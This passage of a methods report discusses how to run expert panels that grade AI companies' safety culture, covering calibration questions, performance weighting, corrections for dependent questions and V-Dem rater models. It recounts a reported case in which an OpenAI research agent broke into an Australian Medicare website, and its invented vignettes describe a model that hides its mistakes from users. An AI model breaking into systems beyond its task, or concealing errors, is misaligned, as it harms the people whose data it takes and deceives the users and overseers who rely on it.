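It is less clear how far skill carries over between subjects. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the answers do not predict performance on questions from the field. In a *Risk Analysis* study, researchers tried calibration questions from outside the experts' field. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting on the combined score but not on calibration, so the gain came from narrower ranges. A culture panel that weighted its experts by their answers to geography questions might therefore get a more confident answer that was no better calibrated.

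### Organisational factors in Dutch construction

The closest anyone seems to have come to applying the classical model to safety culture is a study of human error in the building industry. In *Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors* (2024), Ren, Nane and colleagues asked experts in the Dutch construction industry how much factors such as trust, attitude and communication affect the chance of a mistake. Mistakes in design and construction cause most structural failures, but the industry has no database that links these mistakes to conditions at work.

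The researchers turned each factor into a quantity by fixing everything else. They chose one task, a check, which people normally get wrong 1.1 times in 1,000. They then asked for the probability of an error if one factor were bad and the rest of the situation stayed the same, and again if that factor were good. For communication, "bad" meant that necessary information was missing, poorly communicated or overwhelming. Dividing the answer by the normal error rate gives a multiplier:

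multiplier = probability of error with the factor / 0.0011

A multiplier of 10 means the factor makes errors ten times as likely, and one of 0.5 means it makes them half as likely. Experts gave the usual three percentiles for each probability.

Ren and colleagues invited 24 experts and used the answers of 14, whom they divided into two panels of seven. Each panel assessed nine of the 14 factors, with four in common. The researchers interviewed each expert separately online for an hour and a half, including half an hour of introduction and practice. The experts also answered ten calibration questions about error rates, with answers taken from surveys of the Australian construction industry between 1982 and 1993. They could not tell which questions were for calibration.

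The experts' calibration scores varied widely. One expert in the first panel scored so much higher than the others that the optimised version of the model used only that person's answers. The researchers instead chose a version with item weights, which kept more experts. Its 90% ranges contained the true value for all ten calibration questions, but the same questions had been used to set the weights.

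One of the two experts who dominated the second panel gave the least certain answers of anyone to the calibration questions, but was noticeably more confident on the target questions. This is a warning about performance weighting in general, because caution on the calibration questions may have earned this expert influence over questions that they then answered less cautiously. Item weights make the problem worse because they rise wherever an expert's ranges are narrow. Any panel could easily compare the width of experts' ranges on the two kinds of questions, as Ren and colleagues did.

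The table shows their results for six factors that resemble parts of safety culture.

| Factor | Median multiplier when bad | 90% range when bad | Median multiplier when good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational characteristics | 23.5 | 1.4 to 90 | 0.87 |
| Attitude | 17.3 | 1.3 to 162 | 0.51 |
| Engineering climate | 15.8 | 1.1 to 136 | 0.93 |
| Trust | 9.8 | 1.1 to 25 | 0.66 |
| Quality control | 8.6 | 1.1 to 89 | 0.77 |
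| Information flow | 6.1 | 1.4 to 89 | 0.84 |

Across all 14 factors, bad conditions multiplied the error rate by up to about 25, while good conditions cut it by about half at most. Being physically and mentally unfit for duty had the largest median effect, followed by bad organisational characteristics. Ren and colleagues conclude that the industry should put great effort into reducing the negative effects.

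The medians make the ranking look much more certain than it is. The 90% ranges for organisational characteristics and information flow are almost the same, although one median is nearly four times the other. The three earlier methods of estimating human error that covered organisational characteristics put the worst case at no more than double the normal error rate, compared with 23.5 times here. The researchers suggest that attitude and organisational characteristics were too abstract for the experts to connect easily with concrete experience. Experts would have the same difficulty with an AI company's culture, particularly if they had never worked there.

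The calibration questions tested whether experts could estimate error rates, but could not test whether they knew how much trust or a good attitude changes those rates, because nobody had measured that. The study also assumed that each factor has the same effect on every task. Finally, the 14 experts had to assume that the factor was bad, whereas a culture panel has to judge whether the attitude at a particular company is bad.

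Even so, this kind of study could help a culture panel decide how much to weight each part of culture. For example, experts could estimate how much more often a company would miss a dangerous flaw in a model if staff were afraid to report problems. Such estimates would be a better basis for the weights in an overall grade than each reviewer's private sense of what matters, provided the panel published the ranges too.

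### Doubts about experts on safety risk

Rae and Alexander are sceptical of most expert estimates of the risk of major accidents. They think expert judgement deserves special standing only where experts understand the local causes well. They list several kinds of claims that researchers make without good grounds by processing expert opinions, including that specific companies are safer than others, and they want this practice to stop.

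They argue that experts might judge risk better than laypeople because they have private information, understand the causes, or are good at forecasting in general. Private information helps little with major accidents, because there have been too few similar events to learn from. Experts who rely on the few cases they know may even become more confident without becoming more accurate. People also become skilled at a task by finding out whether they were right, and someone who estimates the risk of a rare disaster usually never finds out.

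Experts do not have a large advantage over laypeople even under good conditions. Rae and Alexander cite an experiment in which insurance underwriters judged risks of death only slightly better than laypeople did, although the underwriters regularly saw data on the subject at work.

Understanding causes helps more. A civil engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a load because a few physical laws determine the answer. Rae and Alexander contrast predicting how carbon dioxide emissions will affect the temperature with predicting how governments will respond to climate change. Predicting what managers will do when an engineer asks them to stop a training run is much more like predicting how governments will respond to climate change.

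Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, longtime critics of the classical model, argue that calibration questions mainly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so a person who knows little about the field could get more weight than a knowledgeable but overconfident expert. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to identify people who describe their uncertainty well, and that this skill should carry over to the target questions. The results from the scrambled panels support Cooke's view that the skill is real and persists across questions, but they don't resolve the concern about knowledge. A culture panel needs members who know something about the companies, and the classical model can identify them only if the calibration questions require the same knowledge.

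Rae and Alexander's doubts about rare events do not apply to safety culture questions such as how many of 100 safety staff would say they could delay a launch, which one honest survey would answer. The lack of feedback is a more serious problem. Experts who have graded AI companies for years have never learned whether their grades were right, so their experience may have made them more confident without making them better at grading. Companies could provide this feedback by letting an outside body survey their staff and publish the results.

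Rae and Alexander also observe that some standards for safety-critical systems require failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate, so an expert who states a probability for such a system is in practice endorsing its design and the process behind it. A reviewer who gives a company a B for culture after reading its policies is doing much the same.

They consider a simple average of expert opinions better than picking one expert at random, and they find no evidence that complicated mathematical processing improves on simple combinations. The results from the Delft panels are some evidence that Cooke's weights do improve on simple combinations, but only for questions like those in the panels.

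### What carries over to judgements of culture

In every test of performance weighting in this section, researchers compared the elicited ranges with measured values, usually from the same field and often from the same kind of source as the training questions. There is no measured value to compare with a letter grade for culture, so no one has shown that experts who score well on calibration questions give better grades.

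The evidence is more relevant if the panel expresses culture as quantities. An expert who is badly overconfident about ten measurable facts will probably also be overconfident about the share of staff who feel able to speak up, because the scrambled panels suggest that overconfidence is a personal habit. It is much less certain that an expert who estimates those ten facts well also knows what goes on inside a company. Experts on the Great Lakes panel could be tested on actual fish catches before they estimated hypothetical ones. The closest equivalent for a culture panel would be actual survey results from AI companies, and hardly any are public.

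## Writing calibration questions about AI companies

An organiser who wants calibration questions similar to "How many of 100 safety staff would say they could delay a launch?" has to look for related facts that will become known, or arrange for someone to collect them.

### The four types

Hanea and Nane classify calibration questions by when the answer becomes available and by subject. Predictions are questions whose answers become available only after the experts have responded, while retrodictions are questions whose answers already exist but the experts don't know them. Either kind can come from the same field as the target questions or from an adjacent field.

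In one of their examples of same-field predictions, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The calibration questions are about the percentages for 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization is due to publish in December 2019. Those years are over, but the questions count as predictions because the only source for the answers has not yet appeared.

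The table gives their ranking, with invented questions for a panel on AI companies.

| Type | Ranking | Illustrations |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, same field | Most desirable | In the anonymous staff survey that an outside body will run at company X next month, what percentage will agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear? How many serious findings will the first outside audit of company Y contain? Of the safety reports that nine companies have promised by 30 June, what percentage will appear on time? |
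| Retrodiction, same field | Reasonably desirable | In the staff survey that company X ran last year and has given to the analyst under seal, what percentage agreed? How many days passed between company Z's discovery of an unpublicised incident and its notice to the people affected? |
| Prediction, adjacent field | Reasonably desirable | In the next edition of a published survey of hospital staff, what percentage will say that they feel free to question a senior colleague? |
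| Retrodiction, adjacent field | Last resort | In an earlier edition of that survey, what was the percentage among staff in operating theatres? |

Analysts mostly use the two types in the middle. Last-resort questions are easy to find because published hospital surveys contain many percentages that no AI expert will have memorised. But little evidence supports using them, since questions from outside the field have so far made panels' answers narrower without making them better calibrated.

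Whether a calibration question is in the same field as the target depends on the target. In Hanea and Nane's example, the questions are based on confidential reports on salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces. They are in the same field if the panel has to estimate infections in those provinces, and in an adjacent field if it has to estimate infections in the whole country. By that strict standard, most of the questions in the table's first two rows are adjacent too. If the target is what staff believe about their power to delay a launch, only the survey questions are clearly in the same field. The questions about late reports and slow notifications concern how a company deals with outsiders, and an expert might answer them well without knowing how managers treat an engineer who objects.

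### Number and form

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, however many target questions there were. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of a day or more. They say these numbers come from practical experience, not from studies of how experts behave or tire. A culture panel could easily have more than 35 target questions. Estimating one quantity each for leadership, speaking up, learning and the power to stop work at nine companies would take 36. With 15 calibration questions added, each expert would have to supply 153 numbers, three for each question.

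The calibration questions should have the same format as the target questions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another, and they cite two studies in which it did not. Experts in those studies gave percentiles for single quantities and also judged how strongly the quantities depended on each other. Those who did well at the first task tended to do worse at the second. So if the target questions are about percentages of staff, the best calibration questions are also about percentages of people.

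The same advice rules out yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company will publish a promised report on time. The organiser can instead ask what percentage of many promised reports will be on time, or how many days late they will be on average. Questions should also use quantities that experts recognise from their own work. A safety researcher may have a good sense of how many weeks a company takes to publish its test results, but would struggle to estimate the number of reports per week of testing.

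A good calibration question also requires the same kind of thinking as the target question. To estimate how many staff feel able to delay a launch, experts have to combine uncertain factors such as what managers have done before, how much staff know about it and how candidly staff would answer. "How many employees signed this open letter?" is a poor calibration question because an expert either remembers the number or doesn't.

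Culture panels would probably include people who study AI companies and people who study safety culture in hospitals or nuclear plants. Hanea and Nane advise a balanced set of questions when a panel covers several disciplines, or separate panels, each with its own questions. They add that researchers do not yet know how well experts can extend their knowledge to adjacent fields. A drawback of the balanced set is that a nuclear specialist could earn a high weight on the hospital questions, and that weight would then apply to the specialist's answers about xAI.

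Predictions have practical advantages over retrodictions. Nobody can look up the answers, so experts can respond in their own time, whereas retrodictions require a facilitator to be present, at least by video. Experts are also less likely to recognise predictions as calibration questions. However, the analyst cannot calculate weights until the outcomes are known.

### The Medicare breach as a worked example

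On 24 September 2026, the Australian government announced that an AI agent belonging to OpenAI had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. An expert elicitation could have included a calibration question about how long OpenAI took to tell the government.

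The most detailed dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, after a senator had requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time:

- 19 June, between 4 and 5 am: OpenAI's agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, tries and fails to get non-public data from another health agency. It then breaks into the Medicare site and retrieves public and non-public data. It is an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones.
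- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security staff have recorded the breach internally, after a review of old test and training runs.
- 10 September, 2.42 am: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws.
- 11 September, 2.12 pm: The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: They confirm that the flaw exists.

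*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. The email was sent on 9 September, American time. Anyone who takes the first date from American reports and the second from Australian ones will miscount the time between them by a day.

An organiser could have written the following question in January 2026:

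*Consider the first publicly known case in 2026 in which an AI company's agent gains unauthorised access to a government computer system. How many days will pass between the company's first internal record of the access and its first written notice to the body that runs the system?*

The question also needs rules for awkward cases. A notice should count when the company sends it, even if nobody reads it, and both dates should be in the time zone of the affected body. If the records show only that the company knew by a certain date, that date counts. The organiser drops the question if no case becomes public before a deadline, and decides in advance what number to enter if the company never gives notice.

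By these rules, the answer is 29 days. Slightly different wording would have led to very different answers:

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | OpenAI's email | 83 |
| OpenAI's internal record | OpenAI's email | 29 |
| OpenAI's internal record | Agency staff find the email | 30 |
| OpenAI's internal record | Prime minister's office hears of it | 38 |
| OpenAI's internal record | Public announcement | 43 |

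Suppose that three experts had answered in January. The first gave 1, 4 and 14 days as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the second 2, 20 and 120, and the third 20, 60 and 200. The true value of 29 days is above the first expert's 95th percentile, above the second's median and below the third's median. If the organiser had counted from the breach, the true value would have been 83 days, which is above the third expert's median as well. The first expert's miss proves little by itself, and only a pattern over many questions would show that this expert expects companies to be more forthcoming than they are.

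The same fact would have made a weak retrodiction in October. By then the news reports had revealed that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and sent the email on 10 September, so the answer had to be between 10 and 40 days. Anyone who had read them might have answered 11, 25 and 39, and would have looked well calibrated without knowing anything about AI companies. The analyst also couldn't have scored every answer in October, because the exact date came out only with the documents in November.

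The 29-day delay is ambiguous evidence about OpenAI's culture. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That could be true of a careful company or of one in no hurry to deliver bad news. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to The Straits Times, he said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. This suggests that OpenAI had been waiting for more information.

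Other details are mixed evidence about OpenAI's safety culture. OpenAI found the breach itself, by searching its old records after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Looking for hidden faults is a sign of a good safety culture. But it sent news of a break-in at a national health insurer to a general inbox, which prime minister Anthony Albanese called unacceptable. The 54 days between the breach and the internal record are evidence of how well OpenAI monitored its agents, but not of its willingness to report what it knew. The published dates don't show whether an employee argued for telling Australia sooner, or what happened to anyone who did.

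The question is still usable despite this ambiguity, because its purpose is to score the experts. An expert who expected a delay of a few days was too optimistic about at least one company, and may be too optimistic about how freely its staff can speak. The organiser should not count the 29 days against OpenAI in the panel's culture rating as if they were a direct measurement.

### Where the answers could come from

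In 2026, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to reveal such facts. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify the victims of their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification. Reporting laws, audits and outside experts working inside the companies could give a panel more answers to work with.

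California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The public is due to get only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. These could settle a question about the number of incidents across the industry, but not one about a named company. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. Outside audits under Illinois SB 315 would start in 2028, so a panel that wanted to base calibration questions on their findings would have to wait more than a year before it could weight its experts.

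Australia's rules are less certain. Albanese announced on 10 November that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review behind the announcement only recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines, and sets neither a rule nor a start date. A calibration question about the first year of Australian reports might therefore take a long time to resolve.

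A legal deadline also changes what a question measures. If the law requires a company to report incidents within 72 hours, most reports will probably arrive shortly before the limit, so an expert who knows the law can answer "about three days" without knowing the company. Questions about what the law leaves open would be more useful, such as how many incidents a company reports voluntarily.

Experts who work inside the companies could answer much better questions. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee wants the government to go further and place independent experts in leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such an expert could find out, for example, the percentage of staff requests to postpone a release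 that managers granted. That is close to the target question and hard to answer from public documents. At the time of writing, however, these are only a pledge and a recommendation, and it is unclear how much the evaluators could disclose.

Companies would not necessarily have to disclose the answers to the public. The classical model requires only that the analyst know them, as with the confidential salmonella reports. This makes a sealed staff survey possible, in which an outside body would survey staff at several companies and give the results only to the analyst. The experts would estimate the results, and the analyst would score their estimates. Full secrecy would conflict with Cooke's condition that reviewers can see all the data, and Hanea and Nane recommend publishing every question. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the questions immediately and the results after a fixed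 period, perhaps a year.

The calibration questions are useful because some companies will refuse such a survey, and a panel will have to estimate the same percentages for them. The panel would then be scored on companies that let outsiders survey their staff but consulted about companies that do not. The second group may well have worse safety cultures, so experts who are right about the first group could be too generous to the second.

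### Questions that reward the wrong skill

Some experts may already know the answers, because the people who know most about an AI company often used to work there and may have seen last year's staff survey. Suppose an expert's information score is normally 1.0, but the expert already knows three of the ten answers, all of which are percentages. For a known answer of 50%, the expert might give 49.5, 50 and 50.5, which scores about 3.8 when the possible answers range from 0 to 100. The expert's average over the ten questions rises to about 1.8, so their weight nearly doubles if their calibration score stays the same. But recalling three numbers doesn't show how well the expert estimates things they don't know.

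The organiser should keep former employees on the panel, ask all experts beforehand which facts they have had access to, and leave a question out of everyone's score if any expert knew the answer. Asking about future events mostly avoids the problem of experts already knowing the answers, although current employees may know of plans. On 1 September, for example, OpenAI staff who knew about the breach could have predicted a notice to Australia far better than any outsider.

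The briefing material can also give away the answers to calibration questions, and Hanea and Nane warn against giving experts literature that contains them. If a panel works from a file of evidence, the simplest safeguard is to ask only about events after the file's closing date. For instance, the evidence for the summer edition of the AI Safety Index closed on 3 June, 16 days before the Medicare breach.

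Companies can also influence which questions get an answer. Suppose companies report five of ten incidents, after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 29 days, and never report the other five. The median of the known delays is 10 days. An expert who accounts for the unreported incidents and gives a median of 60 days for a typical incident will look too pessimistic, while one who trusts the companies will look well calibrated. The experts who best understand the industry's secrecy would therefore lose influence.

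The wording can prevent some of this. The Medicare question covers only publicly known cases, so experts can take the selection into account. Facts from courts, regulators and parliaments are safer than facts from the companies, because the companies have less control over them. OpenAI had no say in whether the Australian minister would table the emails. The organiser should publish the full list of questions before the first interview, and later report which ones never got an answer. Otherwise a company could make experts who think well of it look more accurate by withholding its worst results. If a quarter of the questions may go unanswered, a panel that needs 15 answers should start with 20 questions.

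Experts may also do well because they have read the companies' policies. A question about how many points a whistleblowing policy covers mainly tests whether they have read it. Even questions about conduct can have the same problem when companies mostly follow their published policies. The most useful questions cover cases where a company's behaviour may differ from its written promises. For example, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would from now on notify affected parties immediately. An expert who relies on this statement would estimate a delay of about a day for OpenAI's next incident, while one who doubts that the company has changed would give a much wider range. The next incident will provide some evidence about which expert judges the company better.

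An organiser could check for this problem before the panel meets by giving all the calibration questions to a few specialists who will not serve on the panel and to someone who knows the companies only through their published policies. If the person who knows only the policies does as well as the specialists, the questions do not test judgement of culture and the organiser should replace them.

### Twenty questions about a few companies

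The calibration score relies on an assumption of independence, meaning that a surprise on one question doesn't make a surprise on another more likely. This assumption is doubtful when the questions concern a few companies in one industry. OpenAI searched its old records because of the Hugging Face attack and found the Medicare breach. If a panel had estimated in early 2026 how many incidents each of several companies would disclose by December, one scandal could have pushed many of the answers above the experts' medians.

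Calleo shows that this is unfair to well-calibrated experts. An expert can be right about the uncertainty of every answer and still miss many at once because the misses share a cause, but the model treats each miss as separate evidence of poor calibration. All the experts in Calleo's simulations were perfectly calibrated, so about 5% of them should have scored below 0.05. The table shows how many did.

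| Number of questions | Independent questions | Strongest dependence tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% |

The worst figure, 68%, is for 100 questions, and a panel on AI companies is unlikely to have that many. With 20 questions, about a quarter of the good experts would be wrongly rejected in the model. The problem grows with the number of questions, because related questions add apparent evidence much faster than real evidence. An organiser who follows the advice to use more questions, but writes them all about the same companies, may make the scores less trustworthy.

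Calleo measures the loss with an effective number of questions, the number of independent questions that would contain as much information about an expert's calibration. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, and experts give the usual three percentiles, it is approximately

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × f(ρ)), where f(ρ) = 0.271ρ + 0.214ρ² + 0.150ρ³

Here N is the actual number of questions, and ρ is the correlation, from one question to another, between where the true values fall in the expert's distributions. With a correlation of 0.25, 20 questions are equivalent to about 7.7 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 4.

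Adding more questions helps only up to a point. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ, the effective number stays below 3.684/ρ, however many questions are added. This limit is about 15 for a correlation of 0.25 and about 7 for 0.5. When all the correlations are equal, the formula above levels off lower, at about 12 for a correlation of 0.25 and about 5 for 0.5.

Real questions about AI companies would not all be equally correlated. Suppose that the correlation is 0.5 between two questions about the same company and 0.1 between questions about different companies. These values are guesses, but they show how much the choice of questions matters:

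| 20 questions | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 10 each about 2 companies | 6.3 |
| 5 each about 4 companies | 8.8 |
| 2 each about 10 companies | 11.5 |
| 2 each about 5 AI companies, and 10 about hospitals | 14.8 |

The last row assumes that the hospital questions have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and none with the AI questions. Hospital questions are less relevant, but a scandal in the AI industry does not affect them. It still seems sensible to cover as many AI companies as possible before turning to other industries, because hospital questions mainly provide evidence about an expert's general habits.

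Suppose an expert answers the 20 questions about four companies. None of the true values falls below the expert's 5th percentile, five fall between the 5th percentile and the median, eleven between the median and the 95th percentile, and four above the 95th percentile. The calibration score is 0.022, so with a cut-off of 0.05 the expert gets no weight. If the analyst instead calculates the score as if there had been 8.8 questions, the score is 0.24 and the expert does get weight.

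The software for the classical model already lets analysts reduce the number of questions in this way. Hanea and Nane advise doing so only to compare scores between panels with different numbers of questions. Calleo gives a statistical reason to use the reduction more widely and a rough way to estimate its size from the data. The expert in the example may have been unlucky in a year when everything went worse than anyone could have expected, or may be too optimistic about AI companies. With only one set of true values, no statistical method can fully distinguish between these explanations.

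Calleo's three case studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, asked about the same kinds of quantities in different regions and periods, much as a culture panel might ask about the same kinds of quantities at different companies. By the preferred estimates, the studies' 21, 18 and 20 questions were worth about 11, 13 and 11 independent questions respectively. Under other plausible assumptions, the 21 questions on political violence were worth between 8 and 15. In that study, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 before the correction, and the panel still looked poorly calibrated after it. In the oil study, the correction raised the best expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107, so with a cut-off of 0.05 that expert would fail before the correction and pass after it. The organiser should therefore choose the correction in advance, as with a Delphi panel's definition of consensus.

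The effect on the panel's final answers is smaller than on the experts' scores. Calleo recalculated 45 published studies, counting each question as half a question. In 44% of the studies, more than 5% of the total weight moved, but the expert with the most weight changed in only 9%. In simulations with new questions, the corrected weights did no better than the ordinary ones and sometimes slightly worse, because the ordinary scores penalize every expert too much but still penalize the worst experts most.

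The cut-off made more difference. Weights without a cut-off reduced the simulated panels' errors by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, whereas weights with an optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weights. The simulated experts behaved exactly as the statistical model assumes, which real experts will not. Even so, a panel whose 20 questions may provide only as much information as nine has little basis for giving any expert zero weight, so it would do better without a cut-off.

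## Correcting for raters who use the scale differently

A harsh rater and a lenient one can have the same opinion of a company and still give it different grades. If several raters grade the same cases, an analyst can use the pattern of their grades to estimate how harsh and how erratic each rater is, without calibration questions. Political scientists do this to measure features of democracy, which, like safety culture, have no known true values.

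### How V-Dem models its raters

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) collects expert ratings of almost every country, mostly going back to 1900. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 experts have taken part. The project aims for at least five experts per country and question, including at least three nationals or permanent residents of the country. The experts work separately, and V-Dem publishes each expert's ratings without names.

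One question asks how free citizens are from political killings by the state. The five answers range from systematic killings, typically approved by top leaders, to no killings. The answers in between use phrases such as "occasionally" and "a few isolated cases", which experts can interpret differently. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that even five experts who give a country the same rating may not fully agree about it.

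Their model breaks a rating into three steps:

1. The country has a latent value z, its true position on a continuous scale.
2. Rater r perceives z with a random error, so the perceived value is z + e. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ_r.
3. The rater compares the perceived value with personal thresholds, τ_r,1 to τ_r,4 on a five-grade scale, and gives the grade for the interval in which it falls.

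The probability that rater r gives grade k is therefore

P(grade k) = Φ((τ_r,k − z)/σ_r) − Φ((τ_r,k−1 − z)/σ_r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The lowest grade has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one, so the formula uses minus and plus infinity there.

Here is what the formula gives for three invented raters and an AI company with a latent value of 0:

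| Rater | Thresholds | σ | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and steady | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Lenient and steady | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Harsh and erratic | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale, so differences between raters' thresholds are failures of scale alignment. The error σ determines the reliability of a single rater's perceptions, which is 1/(1 + σ²) if the companies' latent values have a variance of 1. This gives 0.8 for the steady raters and 0.2 for the erratic one.

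A computer estimates z, the thresholds and σ together by finding the values that best explain all the grades. A rater who usually grades the same cases one step lower than everyone else gets higher thresholds, while one who is sometimes above the others and sometimes below, without any pattern, gets a large σ. The estimate of z is then an average of the perceived values, with more weight given to steadier raters.

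The many-facet Rasch model is a simpler relative, which testing organisations use to correct exam marks for strict and generous examiners. Each rater has a single severity, and all raters share the same spacing between grades and the same reliability:

ln(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = z − severity − step k

Step k is the difficulty of getting from grade k − 1 to grade k. A rater who is one unit more severe has 63% lower odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring grades.

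Correcting for raters' severity alone changes the companies' ranking only when raters grade different sets of companies. It could also help the AI Safety Index compare domains graded by different reviewers. V-Dem's model also accounts for uneven thresholds between grades and unequal reliability among raters, so it can change the ranking even when every rater grades every company.

### Connecting raters who grade different cases

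Most V-Dem experts rate only one country. If all of a country's experts give it low ratings, the country may deserve them or the experts may be harsh, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. A panel on AI companies would have the same problem if former employees rated only the company they had worked for.

Grades from different raters can be compared once the raters have some companies in common. Suppose one rater gives companies A, B and C the grades 3, 2 and 2, and another gives companies C, D and E the grades 4, 3 and 4. Their grades for company C are two apart. If that gap comes entirely from the first rater being harsher, the first rater would have given company D a 1, so company B is better than company D despite its lower grade.

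However, a single shared company gives only a rough estimate of how differently two raters use the scale. If each grade has a random error of half a grade, the gap between the two raters' grades has a typical error of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 of a grade. Averaging the gap over four shared companies reduces that error to about 0.35.

V-Dem has created such links in two ways. In bridge coding, 600 to 700 experts have each rated a second country for the whole period. In lateral coding, about 350 experts have each rated several countries, 5.5 on average, for a single date, usually in 2012. V-Dem explains that bridge coding helps most when the two countries have very different histories, because the expert then uses more of the scale. By the same logic, a former Anthropic employee would be more useful as a bridge if they also graded Mistral, at the other end of the Index, than if they also graded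 OpenAI, provided they knew enough about Mistral.

Lateral coding made some countries' scores jump in the year that the lateral coders rated, because some of these experts saw a country quite differently from the experts who had rated its whole history. V-Dem now uses lateral ratings only to learn about the raters. Coppedge and colleagues also report that even their extensive bridge coding does not fully solve the problem of comparing countries.

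Of the personal characteristics studied, only country of origin consistently predicted how experts rate, with domestic experts giving harsher ratings. Such experts may have higher standards, or they may know about abuses that foreigners have missed. If former employees on an AI panel grade their old company harshly because they know more about it, a correction for severity would remove the information they bring. To avoid this, the organiser needs cases on which nobody has inside knowledge.

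### Two invented companies

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case that all raters grade, so that their use of the scale can be compared. For AI companies, two vignettes might read:

*Company P: Ten days before the launch of a new model, the safety team finds that the model sometimes conceals its mistakes from users. The team asks for more time. The executives postpone the launch by three weeks, although a competitor will now release first, and explain the reason to all staff.*

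*Company Q: Ten days before the launch of a new model, the safety team finds that the model sometimes conceals its mistakes from users. The team asks for more time. The executives answer that the date is fixed, and they launch the model on time. They promise to correct the fault later but set no deadline.*

Suppose that the two steady raters from the earlier table grade both vignettes and two real companies, X and Y:

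| Company | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q (objection overruled) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| P (launch delayed) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| X | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both raters place company X halfway between the vignettes, so they agree about it even though their grades are two steps apart. They gave company Y the same grade as each other, but the harsh rater considers it about as good as company P and the lenient rater considers it about as bad as company Q. X and Y have the same plain average, and a reader who judged agreement by the spread of the grades would wrongly conclude that the raters agree about Y and disagree about X.

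In the model, the latent value is about 1 for company P and about −1 for company Q. With the thresholds from the earlier table, the harsh rater's 2 and the lenient rater's 4 both correspond to perceived values between −0.5 and 0.5. For company Y, the harsh rater's 3 corresponds to a perceived value between 0.5 and 1.5, and the lenient rater's 3 corresponds to one between −1.5 and −0.5. The raters must have different information about company Y or interpret the same information differently, so the organiser should ask them about it.

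Vignettes can also show whether a former employee is harsh or well informed. Someone who rates companies P and Q in the vignettes as everyone else does, but rates their old employer much lower than others do, is probably not just a harsh rater.

Two vignettes are too few to locate four thresholds per rater. V-Dem tries to write each vignette so that it falls close to a threshold, where raters with slightly different standards will give different grades. The vignettes don't mention countries or years, and any expert can grade them without special knowledge. Experts can decline to grade them, but the response rate among returning experts has often been close to 80%.

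### When vignettes mislead

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that each rater applies the same thresholds to invented cases as to real ones. Vignette equivalence means that all raters understand a vignette as describing the same level of the trait, apart from random error.

Vignette equivalence has clearly failed if raters put the vignettes in different orders. V-Dem checks for this after each round, and in its 2018 update it replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about 20% of the total. Equivalence could also fail without changing the order of the two vignettes above. A nuclear safety specialist might object that company P's safety team had to ask for a delay at all, and might consider both companies nearly as bad as each other. The specialist would still rank company P higher, so checking the order would not reveal the problem, and the model would wrongly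 attribute the specialist's low grade for company P to severity.

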